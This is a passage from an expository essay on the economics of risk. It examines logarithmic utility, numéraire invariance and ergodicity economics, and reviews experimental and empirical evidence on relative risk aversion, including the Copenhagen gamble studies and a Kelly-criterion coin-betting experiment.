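The expected logarithm ranks (1/2, 3/2) above (1/4, 9/4), but the ranking reverses if the person also receives more than 0.375 from another source in both states.

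These opposite choices do not violate numéraire invariance, even though the person receives the same two offers. Payoffs are total wealth, so the extra income replaces one pair of payoffs with another, and numéraire invariance does not connect the two pairs. Adding 1 multiplies (1/2, 3/2) by (3, 5/3) but (1/4, 9/4) by (5, 13/9), so it is not a change of unit.

The axioms would be much less plausible if they applied to gains instead of total wealth, because a millionaire would then have to be as cautious about betting ten dollars as someone who had only ten dollars.

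This makes the axioms hard to test in a laboratory. Suppose that a participant has logarithmic utility, owns w outside the experiment and receives x to gamble with. The utility is log(w + x), and the relative risk aversion measured on x alone is

x/(w + x).

Suppose a participant has logarithmic utility over total wealth, with 100,000 kroner outside the experiment and 1,000 inside. Their relative risk aversion over the experimental money is then about 0.01, so they should choose almost exactly like someone who cares only about the expected payoff. A participant whose choices instead follow the logarithm of the 1,000 kroner is treating that money separately from the rest of their wealth, and does not have logarithmic utility over total wealth.

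### Near-ruin and fixed needs

Suppose someone can take a bet with a 99% chance of doubling everything they own and a 1% chance of keeping only a 10^−29 share of it. The expected change in the logarithm is

0.99 log 2 − 0.01 · 29 log 10 ≈ 0.686 − 0.668 = 0.018.

This is positive, so a person with logarithmic utility accepts the bet. A billionaire who lost it would have a hundred-quintillionth of a dollar left. Yet the same person refuses any bet that might leave them with exactly nothing, as does someone who follows Kardaras's relative-return relation.

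Now suppose the person needs $20,000 to get through the year, so keeping a 10^−29 share is the same to them as keeping nothing. If no prize could justify any chance of that outcome, they should refuse the 99% bet. If a large enough prize could justify a small chance of it, they should accept some bets that may leave them with nothing. Logarithmic utility fits neither attitude, because it implies accepting the 99% bet but refusing every bet that may leave them with nothing.

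A defender can reply, as Bernoulli did, that wealth includes the ability to earn, so no ordinary bet could leave someone with so little. The case is then irrelevant to most investment decisions, but the theory still covers it because numéraire invariance applies to every positive payoff, however extreme.

Logarithmic utility can also imply too much caution. In the supplement to Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, a person with $10,000 chooses between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, so the person ends with a thousandth of a cent. In each round of process B, wealth grows tenfold with probability 0.9999 and is otherwise divided by 10^200,000. B gives a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, and virtually everyone would choose it. But the average base-10 logarithm of the growth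 factor per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B, so someone who maximizes expected logarithmic utility would choose A.

Both examples arise because, under logarithmic utility, each halving of wealth is an equal loss, even when the wealth is already too small to buy anything.

One can allow for fixed needs by subtracting a subsistence level s from wealth:

u(x) = log(x − s).

Relative risk aversion is then x/(x − s), which is 2 for someone with twice the subsistence level and about 1.1 for someone with ten times that level. With s = 0.5, the payoff (4, 1) has a certainty equivalent of about 1.82, so a sure 1.9 is better. If both options are multiplied by 10, the uncertain payoff (40, 10) has a certainty equivalent of about 19.87, so it is better than a sure 19.

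This person violates numéraire invariance even when the unit is the same in every state. Their preferences still satisfy the axiom if it applies only to the surplus x − s. So an investor whose basic needs are secure could accept the axioms for the rest of their money without accepting them for total wealth.

### The claims of ergodicity economics

Ole Peters argues that the logarithm describes how people should and do behave, but that it has nothing to do with the value they attach to money. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), he replaces the average over possible outcomes with an average over time. He considers the usual expected value irrelevant because a person who loses a bet cannot collect anything from the parallel worlds in which they won.

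When each round adds an independent amount to wealth, the two averages agree for changes in wealth, and when each round multiplies wealth by an independent factor, they agree for changes in its logarithm. Ergodicity economics, which Lawson's axioms were meant to formalize, therefore predicts that people act as if they had linear utility when gains are additive and logarithmic utility when gains are multiplicative.

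Peters also doubts that any decision is isolated. He asks, "Does the individual making the decision die immediately after the event?" Most people do face further decisions, but the outcomes need not multiply the same wealth. For example, someone who settles a lawsuit may spend the money on a house.

The thesis of ergodicity economics differs from the claim that people obey Kardaras's axioms. Suppose a person with 1,000 can toss a coin that leaves them with 1,500 or 600. The mean outcome is 1,050 and the geometric mean is about 949. According to ergodicity economics, the person should accept if the toss is one of many that add 500 or subtract 400, but refuse if it is one of many that multiply wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. Someone with a single ranking of the payoffs from one toss would make the same choice in both cases. Choices that maximize mean wealth in the additive case would therefore support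 ergodicity economics but count against a numéraire-invariant ranking of those payoffs.

Many economists reject the theoretical argument. Doctor and colleagues point out that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. It applies to a single choice by a single person and doesn't require anyone to actually receive the average outcome. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimization with a new metaphysical justification. If so, Samuelson's objection still applies, since proving that a strategy maximizes growth doesn't show that people should want to maximize growth.

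Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, objects that ergodicity economics makes few testable predictions. In a standard portfolio problem, a stock has expected return μ and volatility σ, and a safe asset returns r. Someone who maximizes growth holds a share (μ − r)/σ² of wealth in the stock, while someone with relative risk aversion γ holds (μ − r)/(γσ²). The two shares are equal when γ = 1. If the stock's expected return is 5 percentage points above the safe return and its volatility is 20%, the growth-maximizing share is 125%, so the investor borrows to buy stock. With γ = 2, the share is 62.5%.

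Toda then gives the investor wages and lets them spend money in each of three periods. Expected utility theory can solve this problem once one specifies the utility function and the income, but he doubts that growth maximization can. An investor who took growth maximization literally would spend as little as possible. This is a serious limitation for a theory of household finance. But "pseudoscience" is too strong, because ergodicity economics predicts that people will take fewer risks when gains multiply than when they add, and an experiment could have contradicted that prediction.

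### The Copenhagen experiment

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this prediction in Copenhagen with 18 participants. Each participant started each of two days with 1,000 kroner, about $155, and watched a series of images change this amount. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other each image multiplied the participant's wealth by a fixed factor, from about one half to about two. The researchers did not tell the participants that the days differed.

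After learning the effects of nine images, the participants made 312 choices between pairs of gambles. Each gamble was a fair coin toss between two images. The participants did not see the outcomes. At the end of the day, the researchers drew ten of each participant's chosen gambles at random and applied the results to that participant's wealth.

Linear and logarithmic utility predicted different choices in only 25 of the 312 trials. In those trials, participants chose the option with the higher expected logarithm 72% of the time when the images multiplied wealth and 49% of the time when the images added to it. Because participants showed no clear preference for the option with the higher mean in the additive case, these trials support the prediction about multiplication better than the one about addition.

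Meder and colleagues then used all the choices to estimate each participant's relative risk aversion. The most probable values across the group were 0.15 for additive gambles and 1.15 for multiplicative ones, compared with predictions of 0 and 1. They also compared three models. One switched between linear and logarithmic utility, one used constant relative risk aversion, and one used a version of prospect theory, which values gains and losses separately. They estimated a 97.6% probability that the switching model was the most common in the population the participants came from. The two rival models had to use the same function on both days, so the comparison mostly tests whether people's attitudes to risk stay the same. It would favour the switching model less if the rivals could change too.

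Doctor and colleagues examined an early version of the study and objected that it treated the outcome of each choice as final. Participants received only the total at the end, so expected utility theory should apply to that total. They could hardly calculate how one choice among 312 would affect it, and this was harder on the day when the images multiplied wealth. People usually dislike unknown probabilities, so participants could have been more cautious that day whatever their utility function.

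They also noted that a person may give the better outcome of a fair coin toss more or less weight than one half. With linear utility, someone who gives it less than half prefers an even chance of 60 or 40 to an even chance of 90 or 10, and an analyst who ignores the weights will mistake this for curved utility. Such weighting affects the estimates for both days, so it does not easily explain the difference between them. Dislike of unknown probabilities could explain why caution rose, but not why the estimate rose by almost exactly 1.

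The payment limits are another complication, because participants could take home only between 0 and 2,000 kroner from each day. The upper limit removed the very large totals that make risky multiplicative gambles attractive, while the lower limit protected against heavy losses only on the additive day. Anyone who took these limits into account had a reason to be more cautious on the multiplicative day.

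### Two further experiments

In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues gave 81 people in Brussels 80 choices each between two bets and showed them the numbers. Except in a few easy test questions, the two bets had the same mean, but one was riskier. For multiplicative bets, the safer one therefore had the higher growth rate. Only some respondents saw a running clock. The clock made no difference to choices between additive bets, but people who saw it chose the safer multiplicative bet more often.

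The researchers concluded that intuition favours the growth-maximizing choice. If so, people moved away from that choice when they had more time to think, which is a problem for the view that it is the rational one. The incentives were also poorly suited to the question. Only the six respondents who finished with the most money won cash prizes, so everyone had a reason to take risks that a person with logarithmic utility would refuse.

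Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the Copenhagen experiment with 58 participants and corrected several of its weaknesses. They preregistered the design and analysis. They displayed each participant's wealth throughout, applied the result of every choice immediately, and paid participants in proportion to their final wealth.

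| | Participants | Risk aversion when gains add | Risk aversion when gains multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of ergodicity economics | | 0 | 1 |
| Meder and colleagues | 18 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Skjold and colleagues | 58 | 0.10 | 1.06 |

All 58 participants were more cautious when gains multiplied. The group estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.46 for the multiplicative session. People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44).

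This is good evidence that the effect is real in this kind of task. It is not an independent replication, because Peters and Oliver Hulme worked on both experiments. Both studies excluded people with training in quantitative fields, so participants were unlikely to be applying a formula they had learned.

A stable utility function could produce part of the effect. Suppose someone has logarithmic utility for the final total, has 1,000 points now and expects later rounds to add 9,000. The later gains work like side income, so relative risk aversion measured on the current 1,000 is only 0.1. If later rounds multiply wealth instead, relative risk aversion stays at 1. But if this explains the effect, people should become more cautious in the additive game as fewer rounds remain. Skjold and colleagues found the increase in caution between the two sessions in both halves of the choices when analysed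 separately, which suggests that a stable utility function is not the whole explanation.

Neither experiment shows that people have logarithmic utility over everything they own. Someone who did would have been nearly risk-neutral in both sessions, because the money at stake was small compared with their other resources. Meder and colleagues therefore limit their claim to wealth within the game. The participants seem to have treated the game as a separate account and, when gains compounded, managed it roughly as Kelly would have advised.

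### Betting on a 60% coin

Kelly's coin allows a simpler test, in which people know the odds and choose their own stakes. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were finance and economics students or young finance professionals. Haghani and Dewey told everyone that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Each person kept whatever was left at the end, up to $250, but learned of this limit only when a bet could take them to it.

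| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reached the limit (at least $200) | 21% |
| Finished in between, with $75 on average | 51% |
| Lost nearly everything (less than $2 left) | 28% |

In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, someone who always bet 10%, 15% or 20% of their money had about a 95% chance of reaching the limit.

The average stake was 15%, not far from the Kelly stake of 20%, but play was very erratic. Eighteen people staked everything on a single toss. Some doubled their bets after losses, and others always bet the same small amount. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and nearly half did so more than five times. Those who often bet on tails were more likely to do so after a run of heads, as if they thought tails was due. Only five participants said they had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those did poorly.

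Much of this behaviour is a mistake under any utility function that favours more money. Betting on tails, for example, is worse than betting the same amount on heads. Such mistakes are therefore weak evidence about whether people prefer logarithmic utility to its rivals.

The size of the stakes is harder to interpret. If there had been only one toss, a person with logarithmic utility and $10,000 in the bank would have wanted to stake about $2,000, so even the whole $25 would have been too small a stake. With many tosses to come, a player who loses the $25 can't bet again, which is a reason to stake less. The limit on winnings is another reason for caution near the end. Haghani and Dewey acknowledge that both outside wealth and the limit change the best strategy, so 20% is only a rough standard.

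After talking to the participants, the experimenters thought that most would play better a second time. If people change how they bet once someone explains the game, their earlier bets are poor evidence of what they want. The experiment supports teaching people to bet a steady, moderate share of their money more than it supports any particular share.

### Estimates of relative risk aversion

Within the family of power utilities, the axioms require a relative risk aversion of exactly 1. Economists have estimated it many times from the relation between consumption and asset returns. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies that separate attitudes to risk from willingness to move consumption from one period to another. Journals are more likely to publish some results than others, which had pushed the reported values up.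 After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues find a mean of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Economists usually assume higher values in their models than the estimates support.

The table shows what these values would mean for someone with constant relative risk aversion.

| Relative risk aversion | Best stake on the 60% coin | Share of wealth given up to avoid a fair toss for a tenth of it |
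|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 3% | 3.3% |

The estimates from economics are, on average, compatible with logarithmic utility, while those from finance suggest that investors are more cautious. At the top of the finance range, a person stakes about a seventh as much as someone with logarithmic utility.

A mean relative risk aversion of 1 would not show that most people obey the axioms. Half the population could have a value of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, and then nobody would have numéraire-invariant preferences. The estimates also depend on a model of how people save and spend, and the wide range of estimates in finance suggests that these models leave out something that matters.

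Evidence from investors' portfolios is also inconclusive. If all investors had logarithmic utility and the same beliefs, the market would hold the log-optimal portfolio. Kardaras notes that Long, in a 1990 study, could not determine with statistical significance whether it does.

### Asking people about the axiom itself

Estimating risk aversion tests numéraire invariance only indirectly, because researchers assume a family of utility functions and find the one that fits best. They could test it directly with the earlier example by asking someone to choose between total wealth of (4, 1) and a sure 2.25, in hundreds of thousands of dollars, and later between (4, 4) and (2.25, 9). The axiom requires the person to choose the first option both times or the second both times.

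Even this would show only what people choose. If most people gave different answers, the axiom would describe them poorly but could still be good advice, just as "never bet on tails" was good advice to the people who bet on tails. Nor would it be rational to give the same answer just because most people did.

The researcher could learn more by showing people how the two pairs are related and letting them choose again. Someone who then changes an answer and calls the difference an oversight treats the axiom as a standard for their own choices. Someone who keeps both answers because far more money is at stake in the second state has understood the axiom and rejected it. None of the experiments above included this step.
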